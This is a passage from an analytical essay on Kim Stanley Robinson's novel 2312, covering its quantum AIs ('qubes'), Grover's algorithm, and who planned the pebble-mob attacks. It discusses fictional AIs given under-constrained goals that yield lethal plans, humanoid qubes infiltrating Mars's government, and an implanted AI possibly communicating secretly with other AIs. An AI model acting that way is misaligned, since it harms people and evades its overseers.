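# Kim Stanley Robinson's novel 2312 and its quantum AIs

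## The novel and its quantum computers

*2312* is a science fiction novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, the American author of a well-known earlier trilogy about the settlement of Mars. Orbit published it on 22 May 2012 in the United States and on 24 May in Britain, according to the *2312* reference page on KimStanleyRobinson.info, a site about the author. It won the Nebula Award for Best Novel. The book is part romance and part detective story. Someone is attacking settlements in space, and suspicion falls on "qubes", quantum computers that run artificial intelligence, some of them hidden in manufactured bodies that pass for human. The text supports more than one reading of who is responsible, though readers often summarise the plot as a machine conspiracy against humanity. Samuel Gerald Collins was more careful in *The Networked Frontier* (2013), an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books,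 where he wrote that the forces behind the main attack "seem to be qube humanoids".

By the year 2312 people live nearly everywhere in the solar system with a solid surface. Mercury has one city, Terminator, which rolls around the planet on tracks to stay out of direct sunlight. Engineers have finished terraforming Mars (remaking it so that people can live in the open) and are working on Venus, where a sunshield in space keeps the planet in shadow. Several moons of Jupiter and Saturn have settlements. Thousands of hollowed-out asteroids, called terraria, hold living landscapes. They spin to imitate gravity and also serve as ships. Earth still has eleven billion people and a great deal of poverty, and its seas are eleven metres higher than before. The oldest humans are about two hundred, and many "spacers", the book's term for people who live away from Earth, have heavily altered their bodies.

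Swan Er Hong, the main character, is a Mercurian of about 135 who once designed terraria and now makes art out of landscapes and her own body. Fitz Wahram is a large, slow, toad-like diplomat from Saturn's moon Titan. In Lightspeed's *Interview: Kim Stanley Robinson* (2012), Robinson said the novel began with these two. He wanted a romance between a mercurial person and a saturnine one, and needed a civilisation on both planets "to make the joke work". Inspector Jean Genette of the Interplanetary Police is about a metre tall and partly inspired by Agatha Christie's Hercule Poirot. Wang Wei, on Jupiter's moon Io, is a leading expert on qubes. Kiran is a young Indian emigrant whom Swan meets on Earth. Alex, Swan's grandmother and the most influential person on Mercury, has just died when the book opens. She founded an informal network of about fifteen people, including Wahram, Genette and Wang,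 that secretly investigates the qubes.

### The plot

Swan is mourning Alex when Wahram and Genette hint that the death may have been foul play. She finds a message that Alex left for Wang and carries it to Io, where an unknown attacker strikes at Wang's base and fails. She travels on to a flooded New York, meets Kiran and smuggles him to Venus, where he ends up spying on two rival bosses, Shukra and Lakshmi. Back on Mercury, she and Wahram are outside Terminator when an impact wrecks its tracks. The inhabitants evacuate and the sun burns the city. Swan and Wahram escape by walking through an underground corridor for 45 days.

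Genette works out that the weapon was a pebble mob, many small rocks launched on separate paths so that they all strike together. While travelling with the inspector, Swan meets three strangers who claim to be qubes in human bodies. The investigation leads to a ship adrift in Saturn's atmosphere. Swan also persuades Wahram that spacers must act against poverty on Earth. 12,000 terraria then land their animals on Earth at the same time to restock the wild.

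At a meeting on Titan, Alex's group reports that there are about 400 humanoid qubes. Soon two of the investigators' own qubes detect a second pebble mob, aimed at the Venus sunshield. Passengers abandon their ship in spacesuits so that it can ram the pebbles as they gather, and the shield survives. Genette then organises a round-up of humanoid qubes across the solar system and catches the human who designed them. A starship takes the qubes, the designer and the designer's co-workers into exile. Swan comes across one humanoid qube still at large in New Jersey and lets it go. She and Wahram marry on Mars.

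### A book in pieces

Much of the novel's material on AI is outside that story. Robinson interrupted the plot with other kinds of chapter, a method that KimStanleyRobinson.info traces to John Dos Passos's *U.S.A.* trilogy of the 1930s, by way of John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968). The story chapters follow one character at a time, usually Swan or Wahram. The chapters between them include Extracts, which are scraps of imaginary histories, economics manuals and research papers; Lists; descriptions of planets and moons; and short, unpunctuated Quantum Walk chapters, which give the thoughts of a humanoid qube. Kirkus Reviews (2012) counted 18 Extracts, 15 Lists and three passages of qube thought, and treated them all as padding.

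The padding contains a good part of the novel's information about qubes. The characters use qubes, argue with them and fear them, but one Extract explains how qubes help to run an economy, and another lists their algorithms and raises the question of whether a programmed purpose amounts to a will. The Extracts call for some caution, because they show what people in that world wrote about qubes, and those people may have been wrong. They start and stop abruptly, like web search results, and no character vouches for them. Some date from after the events of the plot, and others have no date.

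### The qubes

A qube is a quantum computer that runs an artificial intelligence, often small enough to wear or implant. Classical computers, descendants of today's, remain in use. The fan encyclopedia TV Tropes describes them as very powerful but ultimately limited, whereas a qube joins a quantum computer to a large classical one. Libarynth's *2312*, a set of reading notes, quotes the passage in which Wang shows Swan a map of power in the solar system. Red stands for human power, light blue for classical computers, and dark blue for quantum ones. A big dark-blue ball sits near Jupiter. Most of the blue dots belong to a single web, while the red clumps are smaller and fewer, with far fewer lines between them. The map helps explain why Alex distrusted qubes. She also distrusted electronic communication generally, and had a theory that the solar system had split into so many small states because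 humans were unconsciously resisting the qubes' growing power.

The qube readers come to know best is Pauline, which Swan had implanted in her head. Sara Martín's *A Celebration of Mature Love* (2022) lists it among Swan's many modifications as a "subdural" computer, one beneath the membrane that covers the brain. Pauline records what Swan sees and talks with her constantly, naming the rhetorical devices in other people's sentences or supplying a recipe for a successful revolution. It also has what the novel calls a decision rubric, a rule that forces it to stop weighing possibilities and give one answer. In the same passage, Swan isn't sure she has such a rule herself.

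Genette's wristwatch is a qube named Passepartout, like the valet in Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*. Wang, who is credited with two of the founding qube algorithms, has a qube on Io that is one of the most powerful anywhere. It helps the investigators identify the ship that may have launched the pebbles, and later, with Pauline, it discovers the threat to Venus. Alex's group therefore depends on qubes to investigate qubes, and has no comparable tool for checking their answers.

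Qubes also do much of the economic planning off Earth. Mercury, the settlements around Jupiter and Saturn, and a number of terraria belong to a league called the Mondragon Accord, which Robinson named after a Basque town run as a system of nested cooperatives, including a bank. In the league, housing, food and other necessities are shared, as they are among scientists at an Antarctic station, and private trade survives at the margin in nonessentials. The Accord's AIs do what prices do in a market, matching what people make with what people want. In the Extract that Libarynth quotes, they plan the economy every year and then correct the plan several times a second. The Extract calls this a "qube-programmed Mondragon" and offers two alternative labels, one referring to Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel, who designed a planned economy without central command, and the other to Francis Spufford,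 whose *Red Plenty* tells of Soviet attempts to plan with computers.

The qubes are already running a large part of human life before anyone finds one in a human body, and the people of the Accord mostly accept it. Robinson was less sure that computers could run an economy. He told Lightspeed that the subject is badly under-theorised, that complications may multiply too fast for even the strongest computers, and that the idea was "very much a question rather than a statement". It tempted him because of how fast a quantum computer could factor a large number, which means finding the numbers that multiply together to make it. He said that factoring a thousand-digit number would take about twenty minutes instead of 100 billion years. This is a weak basis for optimism about economic planning, because factoring has a special mathematical structure that a quantum method can exploit, and nobody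 has shown that planning an economy has one too.

### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of the two, in which each value has a weight called an amplitude. Gilles Brassard (1997), a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, explained in *Science* that a register of *n* qubits can hold all 2ⁿ possible values in superposition, and that one operation acts on every one of them. Measuring the register gives only one value, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and the rest are lost. A quantum computer that tried everything at once and then measured the result would therefore do no better than a blind guess. The programmer has to make the amplitudes interfere so that the amplitude of the right answer grows and those of the wrong answers shrink.

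Lov Grover found a way to do this for searching in 1996. Brassard's example is a phone book in which you know the number and want the name. With *N* entries in no useful order, an ordinary computer has to check about half of them on average. Grover's algorithm starts by giving every entry an amplitude of 1/√*N* and then repeats two steps. It flips the sign of the amplitude for the entry whose number matches, then reflects every amplitude about their average.

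With four entries, each starts with an amplitude of ½. The flip turns the right one into −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Reflection about ¼ then takes the three wrong entries from ½ to 0 and the right one from −½ to 1, so measuring the register after one round is certain to give the correct answer. In a large phone book, each early round adds only about 2/√*N* to the right amplitude, so the search needs roughly √*N* rounds, or more exactly (π/4)√*N*. The search has to stop at the right moment, because further rounds shrink the amplitude again. Brassard repeated a colleague's comparison with a soufflé, which falls if you open the oven too early and burns if you leave it in too long.

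According to Libarynth, one of the novel's Extracts describes a search that would take a classical computer a year at a billion tries a second, but would take a qube only 185 searches. That figure is far too low. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the classical machine makes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tries, and Grover's algorithm would need roughly the square root of that, about 180 million. In 185 rounds it could handle a list of some tens of thousands of items, which the classical machine would finish in well under a thousandth of a second.

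The missing word is almost certainly "million". Brassard's article considers an eavesdropper who wants the 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard, then a common cipher. Trying keys one after another would take 2⁵⁵ attempts on average, more than a year at a billion a second, while Grover's method would need "a mere 185 million". That same year two students at Imperial College London, Simon Bone and Matias Castro, wrote *A Brief History of Quantum Computing*, which a blog reposted in 2011. It gives the same cipher, search time and rate of a billion keys a second, but "only 185 searches" for Grover's method. In *Grover's algorithm: number of searches* (2019), a question-and-answer thread about the students' puzzling number, a contributor pointed to Brassard's figure.

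Libarynth's notes are one reader's transcription, so Robinson's wording can be confirmed only in the printed book. But a transcription error seems unlikely, because the Extract and the students' report share more than the number. Both describe a database "effectively distributed over a multitude of universes" and mention caffeine molecules as a material for quantum computing. The report also gives the twenty minutes that Robinson quoted for factoring a thousand-digit number. He probably read the report, or something copied from it.

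The correct figure of 185 million is lower than (π/4)√*N*, which is about 211 million for a 56-bit key, because it allows for stopping the search early. In *Quantum Information Processing*, a conference paper also from 1997, Brassard described the 185 million as an expected number, an average over many searches. A searcher who stops after about 0.58√*N* rounds has an 84 per cent chance of success and can start again after a failure. The average number of rounds is then 0.58 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.69, times √*N*, which is 185 million.

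The error does the story little harm. A qube that ran a billion rounds a second would finish 185 million in about a fifth of a second, and doing a year's work in that time would still be startling. But the speedup applies only to particular kinds of problem. Bone and Castro warned that a quantum computer would multiply numbers no faster than an ordinary one.

Speed of this kind doesn't give a machine aims or awareness either. Someone has to supply Grover's algorithm with the test for a correct entry, and the algorithm works the same way whether that entry is a cipher key or a phone number. An ordinary computer could in principle carry out the same calculation, only far more slowly, so if a qube wants or feels something, the quantum hardware alone cannot be the reason. One would have to look at its program and at whoever wrote it. The Extract with the 185 searches goes on to raise similar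 questions about whether a purpose that a programmer puts into a machine counts as the machine's own will, and whether a quantum computer could program itself.

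## Who is responsible for the attacks

Four places come under attack in the novel: a terrarium, Wang's base on Io, the city of Terminator and the Venus sunshield. The terrarium, the first target, loses its air, and Genette comes to believe that the same kind of weapon hit Terminator. The attack on Io fails, and it remains unclear who was behind it. KimStanleyRobinson.info attributes it to an "unknown assailant", and its account of Genette's solution mentions only Terminator and Venus.

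The death toll at Terminator is low for the loss of a whole city. Libarynth quotes a figure of 83 deaths, most from health emergencies and accidents with spacesuits and airlocks. TV Tropes gives a total of about 3,000 deaths for the whole plot, so if that figure is right, nearly all the victims must have died on the terrarium. If the attack on the sunshield had succeeded, it would have killed everyone on Venus.

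### How a pebble mob works

Settlements in 2312 have automatic systems that detect and protect against incoming rocks. A pebble mob gets past these systems because it becomes a single large object only at the last moment. If an attacker breaks a boulder 30 metres across into pieces 3 metres across, the thousand pieces have the same total mass, but each reflects only a hundredth as much light as the boulder and would do little damage alone.

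The attacker launches the pebbles separately from millions of miles away, at different speeds and in different directions, so that their orbits around the sun bring them all to one point at the same moment. They come together seconds before they strike, which leaves the defences no time to respond, and their combined energy equals that of the whole boulder.

The aim has to be extremely precise. Launching a pebble one millimetre per second too fast would, by itself, put it about 32 kilometres off after a year. The attacker also has to account for the planets' gravitational pull on every pebble. Genette concludes that only qubes could have calculated the orbits.

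The first reason to suspect qubes in the attack on Terminator is the difficulty of the calculation. That inference is reasonable in the world of the novel but weak in ours. Astronomers already compute the orbits of huge numbers of asteroids on ordinary computers, and nobody has shown that the work requires a quantum one. The hard part of a real pebble mob would be launching each rock at exactly the right speed and knowing every small force on it, including the pressure of sunlight. A reader who doubts that the calculation is so difficult therefore has less reason to accept that qubes were involved.

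### The mistake in the calculation

Genette also thinks that an error in the calculation would point to human culprits. KimStanleyRobinson.info reports this without naming the error, but it was almost certainly a failure to account for relativity. In a passage from the novel, Pauline calculates how far this mistake would cause an impactor launched from the asteroid belt a year earlier to miss a spot on Mercury. KenJackson quoted the passage in a Physics Forums thread, *Calculating relativistic effects of motion in solar system*, to ask whether its physics was sound.

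Mercury's elliptical orbit itself slowly turns, a motion called precession. Pauline gives the total as 5,603.24 arc seconds per century (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's theory of gravity leaves 42.98 of them unexplained, and Einstein's general relativity accounts for that remainder. Pauline says that ignoring the remainder would cause a miss of 13.39 kilometres.

The exact figure of 13.39 is doubtful. Relativistic precession turns Mercury's orbit by about 0.43 arc seconds a year, or some 120 kilometres at the planet's average distance from the sun. The real miss would also depend on where Mercury was in its orbit and how the attackers had fitted its earlier motion, so nobody could get the figure from the precession alone. But the principle holds, because an attacker who ignored relativity would calculate Mercury's position slightly wrong, and the pebbles could meet perfectly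 and still hit the wrong spot.

This is why the error suggests that a person made it. The arithmetic is sound but leaves out the relativistic term. Pauline produces that term at once, so a qube choosing its own equations would presumably have included it. A person who told a qube which equations to use could easily have forgotten it.

The omission is decent evidence that a human set up the calculation, though a badly programmed qube might have made the same omission. It is much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, since a person might have set up the calculation for a plan that a machine had proposed.

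The physical evidence also points to people, but not to anyone in particular. Genette, Swan and Wahram board the suspected launch ship in Saturn's clouds and trace it to a firm on Earth before it sinks. Wahram, unimpressed, reflects in a line that Libarynth quotes that the investigation has narrowed the likeliest suspects down to the population of Earth.

### The quarrel on Venus

The motive concerns the terraforming of Venus, which is controlled by a secretive body called the Working Group. Venus turns so slowly that about 117 Earth days pass between one sunrise and the next, and it gets nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth. The sunshield protects Venus from the heat, but it leaves the whole population dependent on one structure. Lakshmi, one of the two rival bosses Kiran works for, wants to bombard Venus with asteroids instead, so that it spins faster and no longer needs the shield.

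There was a sensible argument for that. A planet whose people all die if one object breaks is in danger, as the attack shows. According to TV Tropes, Lakshmi's faction did rid Venus of this danger, but the 3,000 people died and about a century of terraforming was wasted. There was also money in it. Lakshmi had been building coastal towns at a lower level than other people's, presumably because she expected the sea to end up lower after the bombardment. TV Tropes calls much of the plot a real estate scam.

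Kiran's errands for Lakshmi connect her to the humanoid qubes. He helps move her secret shipments across Venus and discovers that one seems to contain live people and another human eyeballs. The later discovery of manufactured bodies suggests that these were finished qubes and spare parts. According to Heinonen's (2017) University of Helsinki thesis, *Our Horizontal Brothers and Sisters*, the qubes were made on Venus, and someone inside the assembly plant released a few after realising that they had become conscious.

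Alex's group believes that the 400 or so humanoid qubes program themselves, perhaps because their makers gave them the loosely limited goal of solving problems. Their designer is a young human lawn bowler whom Swan had suspected of being a qube.

Genette's theory is that people who wanted to be rid of the sunshield asked qubes how best to do it, and nobody had properly limited what answers the qubes could give. Genette arrests the designer and the humanoid qubes, so they certainly exist, but much of the theory is inference. Mihelich-Morissette's McGill University thesis on Robinson's utopian heroes quotes the relevant lines: "I think the attacks on Terminator and Venus were political", and "I suspect they were approved by Lakshmi". The thesis goes further than Genette and says that everyone recognises Lakshmi and the programmers as the true villains.

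The theory also explains some attacks better than others. A quarrel over the sunshield gives someone a reason to destroy it, but no obvious reason to destroy a terrarium or a city on Mercury. Those attacks could have been rehearsals, or Lakshmi's faction could have had another grievance against Mercury, but either explanation needs its own evidence.

### Aims, means and answerability

Whether the qubes were responsible depends on whether they were agents. An agent has aims, chooses means to achieve them, and is answerable, meaning it can understand objections to what it does and fairly be blamed for it. A person who plans a murder meets all three conditions. A guided missile has a target and adjusts its course, but it is not answerable.

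In a passage that Libarynth quotes from the Extract with the 185 searches, Robinson asks whether a programmed purpose is a will, whether such a will could be free, and whether this programming differs from the way genes and brains program people. He then introduces the "servile will", a will in bondage, and asks whether humans have one too.

People have aims of their own even though they don't choose their genes or early upbringing. So the fact that somebody else gave a qube its aims doesn't show that those aims aren't its own, unless the same reasoning also applies to people.

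The two may still differ. People can often notice an aim, find it bad and give it up. Whether a qube can do that depends on how it works, including whether a quantum computer could program itself, which is the Extract's last question. Alex's group thinks the humanoid qubes do program themselves. Genette, however, calls them "quantum computers that now can't tell whether what they're doing is good or bad". If both are right, the qubes can have aims and choose means without being answerable for what they do.

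Genette applies the idea of the servile will to people as well. In a conversation with Swan that Libarynth also quotes, the inspector tries to explain why well-fed people still do terrible things, and suggests that a will in bondage feels defiled and guilty and turns against something outside itself. The idea then covers both human criminals and programmed machines, which makes it harder to blame the attacks on qubes simply because they are machines.

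### A conspiracy of machines

Kara.Reviews' *Review of 2312* reflects the popular version of the plot when it complains about the long walk under Mercury: "Get back to the killer quantum computers already!" Collins more carefully located the threat in the "clandestine coordination of qubes" and their humanoid extensions, but also mentioned the Venusians who made the body parts and the humans who had enabled the qubes.

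If the qubes planned the attacks themselves, they must have had aims of their own and acted together, and the attacks must have served those aims. There is some support for separate aims, since Alex's group says the qubes program themselves, and Wahram imagines fugitive qubes choosing new goals by "some self-invented algorithm of survival". But he also allows that they may be pursuing goals someone gave them. In any case, qubes trying to survive would have reason to hide and little reason to attack Venus.

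The evidence that the qubes acted together is weaker. Wang's map shows most of the solar system's computers in a single web, but computers that exchange data need not share a plan. Swan meets three supposed qubes travelling together. The best evidence of a joint effort is a passage, cited by Mihelich-Morissette, in which humanoid qubes are found to have infiltrated the government of Mars and pushed it into isolation, though this may have been their makers' policy. The words "there will be helpers" in one Quantum Walk chapter may refer to a lab assistant who was letting qubes go rather than to a conspiracy.

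The Quantum Walk chapters are more evidence against a qube conspiracy than for one. Their narrator, a humanoid qube, is on the run and trying to work out how people behave. According to Heinonen, the Venusians are hunting the escaped qubes, so the narrator has to treat every human as a possible threat. It gives no sign of belonging to a movement. It is just one of 400 qubes, but these chapters are the only place where Robinson shows a humanoid qube's thoughts, and he could have included a conspiracy in them.

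In the one clear case of qubes working together, Pauline and Wang's qube save Venus by discovering the pebble mob aimed at its sunshield. The accounts differ on who started the search. According to KimStanleyRobinson.info, Swan had the two qubes investigate. According to Mihelich-Morissette's thesis, Swan told Pauline about the meeting on Titan and asked what they should do, and Pauline then decided to contact Wang's qube. If the thesis is right, the qubes coordinated against the attackers partly on their own initiative.

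The conspiracy theory fails most clearly on the last requirement, motive. No evidence shows that qubes had a reason to want the sunshield gone, whereas Lakshmi had a plan that depended on its loss. The passages on the attacks show only that qubes could have coordinated them on their own account, which is the possibility that first frightened Alex's group.

### A human plot with machines as tools

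In Heinonen's reading, the Venusians instead used humanoid qubes to carry out acts of terror. On this view, the people had the aim, chose the means and should take the blame. The evidence is strongest for the aim. Lakshmi wanted the shield gone, her towns stood to benefit, and her shipments tie her to the qubes. The mistake about Mercury, the firm on Earth and the human designer also fit this reading.

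The case is weaker on means, because it leaves unclear what the humanoid qubes did. A pebble mob needs a computer and a ship, and neither has to look like a person. A human face is useful for getting into a government or past a guard, so the infiltration of Mars explains the qubes' human bodies better than the pebble attacks do. Calling the humanoid qubes the attackers combines two discoveries that Genette makes separately, the qube-computed orbits and the qubes in human form. This link is one of the less secure parts of the theory.

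The method is also a strange choice for Lakshmi. Destroying the shield without warning would have killed everyone on the planet she was trying to develop, including her own workers. She may have been ruthless enough to accept that, or she may have planned to get her own people out. But the mismatch between her goal and what the attack would have done is the best reason to look beyond an ordinary human plot.

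According to TV Tropes, the book's main villain, whom the site doesn't name, grew up in one of the worst of the terraria settled by cults. Libarynth quotes a passage that asks whether a person still counts as human after mistreatment has made them act "like an algorithm". If the villain is the designer of the qubes, that person's history raises the same doubts about responsibility as the qubes do. A terrible childhood can reduce the designer's blame, but it doesn't shift that blame to the qubes.

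### A goal without limits

Genette's explanation starts from that mismatch. A goal is under-constrained when someone gives it to a machine without the limits they would have wanted, so that a harmful solution counts as a success. The machine can then do harm without hating anyone or even misunderstanding the words of the request.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a qube ranks plans by the probability that the sunshield is gone within ten years. Persuading the Working Group scores 0.2 and a pebble mob scores 0.9, so the qube recommends the pebble mob. Now suppose the score also drops by 0.001 for every expected death. Even if only 10,000 people lived on Venus, a 90 per cent chance of killing them all would lower the pebble mob's score by 9, and the qube would recommend persuasion instead. The qube searches the same way in both cases, but in the second the people who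 wrote its goal remembered to count deaths.

The inspector's statement in Mihelich-Morissette that the qubes have "intentionality without adequate limits" supports this reading, as does the belief of Alex's group that their original objective was too loose. It would explain why the solution is technically brilliant but insane in human terms. It also fits the mistake about Mercury, where somebody again seems to have given a machine an incomplete problem and received an exact answer.

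Even if the qubes only supplied a plan in answer to a question, somebody still had to get hold of a ship, load it with rocks and launch them. If people did this, they had seen the plan, or enough of it to ask questions, and the bad instruction no longer excuses them. Genette's suspicion that Lakshmi approved the attacks suggests this, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the qubes merely took a request too literally. If qubes carried out the plan without approval, they went beyond answering a question and pursued the goal themselves. That is closer to the machine conspiracy, though people had given them the goal.

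TV Tropes first calls a "poorly constrained qube" responsible for the attack on Mercury, then adds that a qube at least came up with the method. The second version has better support. It makes the attacks a human project in which a machine probably supplied the worst idea, and it leaves open how much the people who used that idea understood. If Pauline's example matches the real attack, the pebbles were in flight for a year before they reached Mercury, so some of those people had a long time to think about it.

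## What can be known about a qube's mind

Genette's explanation of the attacks depends on what certain machines were computing and why, but nobody in the novel can look inside a qube to check. The characters' suspicions also combine three questions that need different evidence: whether a particular person is really a machine, what a known machine is doing or telling others, and whether it is conscious. A hospital scanner could answer the first. The other two are hard to answer because of opacity, the difficulty of telling from outside what a machine is computing, wants or feels.

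### Telling a machine from a person

On a terrarium, Swan meets three strangers who claim to be qubes. Libarynth quotes her reasoning that no real people would spend all day "pretending to a stranger that they were robots", so the three must be robots.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because, although such pranksters are rare, humanoid qubes are rare too. There are about 400 of them and eleven billion people on Earth alone, or roughly one humanoid qube for every 28 million humans. Unless these qubes are much more common among travellers on terraria, the strangers' behaviour would have to be millions of times more likely in a qube than in a bored human for "robots" to be the better guess. A qube in hiding also has good reason not to announce itself. Swan partly recognises the problem, since she reflects that people do odd things all the time and isn't sure what she is facing.

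Swan could have tested them with arithmetic. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would immediately be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. The test can't expose a machine pretending to be a man, because the machine can answer slowly and make mistakes on purpose. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. In *2312* the test can't expose a human either, because anyone with an implant like Pauline could get the right answer from it at once.

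Turing's essay introduced the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Typing kept the witnesses' bodies from affecting the result. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, which the makers of the humanoid qubes did.

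The narrator of the first Quantum Walk chapter listens to humans talking to one another and remarks that "they pass the Turing test it isn't very hard to do". The trick, it says, is to ask a question and seem distracted. It concludes that humans "need a better test". The joke is that the "they" who pass are apparently the humans, whose conversation is being judged by a machine that thinks passing proves very little.

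Recent studies support this complaint. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a version in Finnish with 36 judges. At the end, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Thirty of them relied at some point on writing style, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgements based on style were wrong more often than right.

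Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the result depends as much on the judges as on the machine. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. A humanoid qube has a body that could fall, but if it has no emotions, the climbers might still recognize it as a machine.

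Swan also misjudges the designer of the humanoid qubes, who plays bowls with her on the terrarium Chateau Garden. The designer is human but plays so well that Swan suspects a machine, and she is right to be suspicious of the bowler even though that guess is wrong.

Her feelings are no better as a guide. The novel mentions the "uncanny valley" when she meets the three strangers. In the passage that Libarynth quotes, people would be comfortable with an intelligent robot in a box, or with one they couldn't distinguish from a human, but anything in between would fill them with disgust and fear. The idea comes from a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised translation, plots people's affinity for a thing against its likeness to a human. A factory robot scores close to zero on both. Affinity is fairly high for a toy robot with a face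 and limbs, falls below zero for a realistic artificial hand, and rises again towards a healthy person. Mori was writing about looks and movement rather than intelligence, and in his account people are indifferent to the plain machine, whereas in the novel they are comfortable with it.

Mori's example of the artificial hand applies to Swan. He says the eerie feeling comes when someone realises that a hand they took for real is artificial. Swan's strangers told her that they were artificial, so she could have felt the same eeriness whether they were qubes or people playing an unpleasant game.

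Wahram later reflects that any X-ray machine would show what a humanoid qube is. But investigators would have to get the suspect in front of one, and Swan knows people who can avoid that. Her former partner Zasha smuggles Kiran off Earth using boxes that supposedly hold soil or worms, which nobody inspects because of an understanding. Investigators also couldn't just search for quantum hardware inside a human head, because that would pick out Swan.

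### What Pauline might be passing on

An X-ray of Swan would show where Pauline is but not what it is doing. Zasha dislikes that Pauline records everything Swan sees, and warns Swan that her implants could make her "some kind of post-human thing". The more practical worry among Alex's colleagues, as Collins notes, is that Pauline may be secretly in touch with other qubes. Genette and many others ask Swan, "Can you turn it off?"

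If Swan turns Pauline off, Pauline goes quiet but could still be listening. Anything recorded earlier would also remain, and Pauline could pass it on later. To confirm that Pauline was off, somebody would have to examine the hardware in Swan's head or watch for signals coming out of it. The group relies on Swan instead, and if Mihelich-Morissette's account is right, she breaks the secrecy herself by telling Pauline about the Titan meeting. Her doing so helps save Venus, which counts against the view that the secrecy was wise.

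The group's other precautions are old-fashioned. Members meet in person and carry messages by hand. Swan takes Alex's message to Wang by way of two terraria, although a radio signal from Mercury to Jupiter takes less than an hour, and she has to tell Genette about the Titan meeting. The network therefore depends heavily on its members' memories. After Alex dies, Kirkus Reviews recounts, Genette and Wahram wonder whether she left any information about her work.

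According to Kara.Reviews, the group wanted to know whether some qubes had self-awareness and an agenda of their own. A machine could have either one without the other. Secrecy is a sensible precaution against a hostile agenda, but it doesn't show whether the qubes have one.

Wang's map of human and computer power doesn't show that either. It uses quantities including capital, population, minerals, treaties and military equipment to show power and the potential for power. A computer that only ran a city's air supply could appear on it as a large blue dot. The big, sinister-looking dark-blue ball near Jupiter is probably Wang's own qube on Io.

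Alex's idea that the solar system splintered as an unconscious defence against qubes is even harder to check. People don't document unconscious motives, and there are simpler explanations, such as distance and the separate founding of so many settlements. Earth was full of quarrelling states long before qubes existed. The Mondragon Accord, a large alliance that depends on qubes, is also evidence against her idea.

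If billions of people can carry out a strategy that none of them knows about, qubes might be able to do the same, though Alex may not have intended that implication. An investigator could then read every qube's complete records, find no plot in any of them, and still not have ruled out a joint effort.

### The thoughts of a humanoid qube

The three Quantum Walk chapters give readers a source that no character has. Commentators disagree about what is in them. L. Timmel Duchamp, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons in 2013, puts the machine's "thoughts" in quotation marks, and KimStanleyRobinson.info uses the more cautious phrase "thoughts or processes". Kirkus describes the novel's qubes as not yet truly sentient, while Heinonen considers the escaped qubes conscious.

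In the first chapter, the narrator concludes that humans have "data-poor environments inside them", but adds "or so it would seem by how they speak", recognizing that speech may be a bad guide. People make the same inference, without that caveat, when they hear dull conversation from a machine and conclude that it has no mind.

In the second, the narrator defines true cognition as solving a problem under novel conditions, and observes that its own conditions have been novel "ever since you left the building ever since you started thinking". By its own definition, life on the run is a test of whether it can think. The narrator may be addressing itself as "you" or replaying somebody else's words. "Remember me", "there will be helpers" and "you are defective" all sound like the parting instructions of whoever let it out.

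It then lists ecologists' terms for how two species affect each other. Competition harms both, mutualism benefits both, and predation and parasitism benefit one at the other's expense. It also describes species that prey on each other at different stages of growth. It doesn't apply these terms to humans and qubes, but it has an obvious reason to be interested in them because it is being hunted. The last case should worry its hunters, since the roles could reverse.

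These chapters show plenty of thinking, including memory, self-assessment and doubt, but no clear sign of pain, pleasure or fear. This agrees with the group's finding that the humanoids have no emotions. Robinson told Lightspeed that people overestimate "how much computers might have a will or intention", yet he gave this computer the kind of interior monologue that novelists use for human minds. The monologue doesn't settle whether the computer has a mind, because a writer could give one to a machine without a mind.

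If the humanoids really had no emotions, they might be unable to suffer even if they were conscious. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, distinguishes consciousness, which is having experiences of any kind, from sentience, which is having experiences that feel good or bad. He gives the example of sharks, which lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart. We can therefore know that sharks don't experience colour without deciding whether they are conscious at all. In the same way, a machine with no states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious can't suffer, whether or not the machine is conscious.

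The philosopher David Chalmers calls a conscious being with only neutral experiences a Vulcan. If the group is right, the humanoid qubes are either Vulcans or not conscious. McClelland assumes that only sentient beings have moral claims. If that is also true, exile could not wrong the qubes. Chalmers and other philosophers think that a Vulcan would still matter morally.

Behaviour is weak evidence that a qube is conscious. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) warns that systems trained on human data may mimic signs of consciousness without being conscious, and it asks for evidence about how a system is built as well. Humanoid qubes are an extreme case, since their makers built them to pass for people. An observer can learn almost nothing from a humanoid qube's smile, and a blank face may only mean that the imitation is poor.

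A sound finding about a qube's emotions would have to come from examining its program, but the group believes that these qubes program themselves. A qube that had no emotions when examined might have programmed some into itself by the following year. Even a fugitive qube that felt nothing might rank capture as the worst possible outcome and do everything it could to avoid it. McClelland notes that some psychologists think human emotions can guide behaviour without being felt, so the absence of felt fear wouldn't by itself show that the qube had no fear-like state.

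### The exile

The starship that carries the humanoids and their makers into exile is called Nix, and the authorities assemble its passengers at Pluto and its moon Charon. A reader has to reconstruct the case for sending them away from what the characters believe and do. It probably runs as follows:

1. Somebody used qubes to plan attacks that killed thousands and could have killed everyone on Venus, and humanoid qubes infiltrated the government of Mars.
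2. The humanoids program themselves and, in Genette's view, can't tell whether what they are doing is good or bad, so nobody can predict what they will do next.
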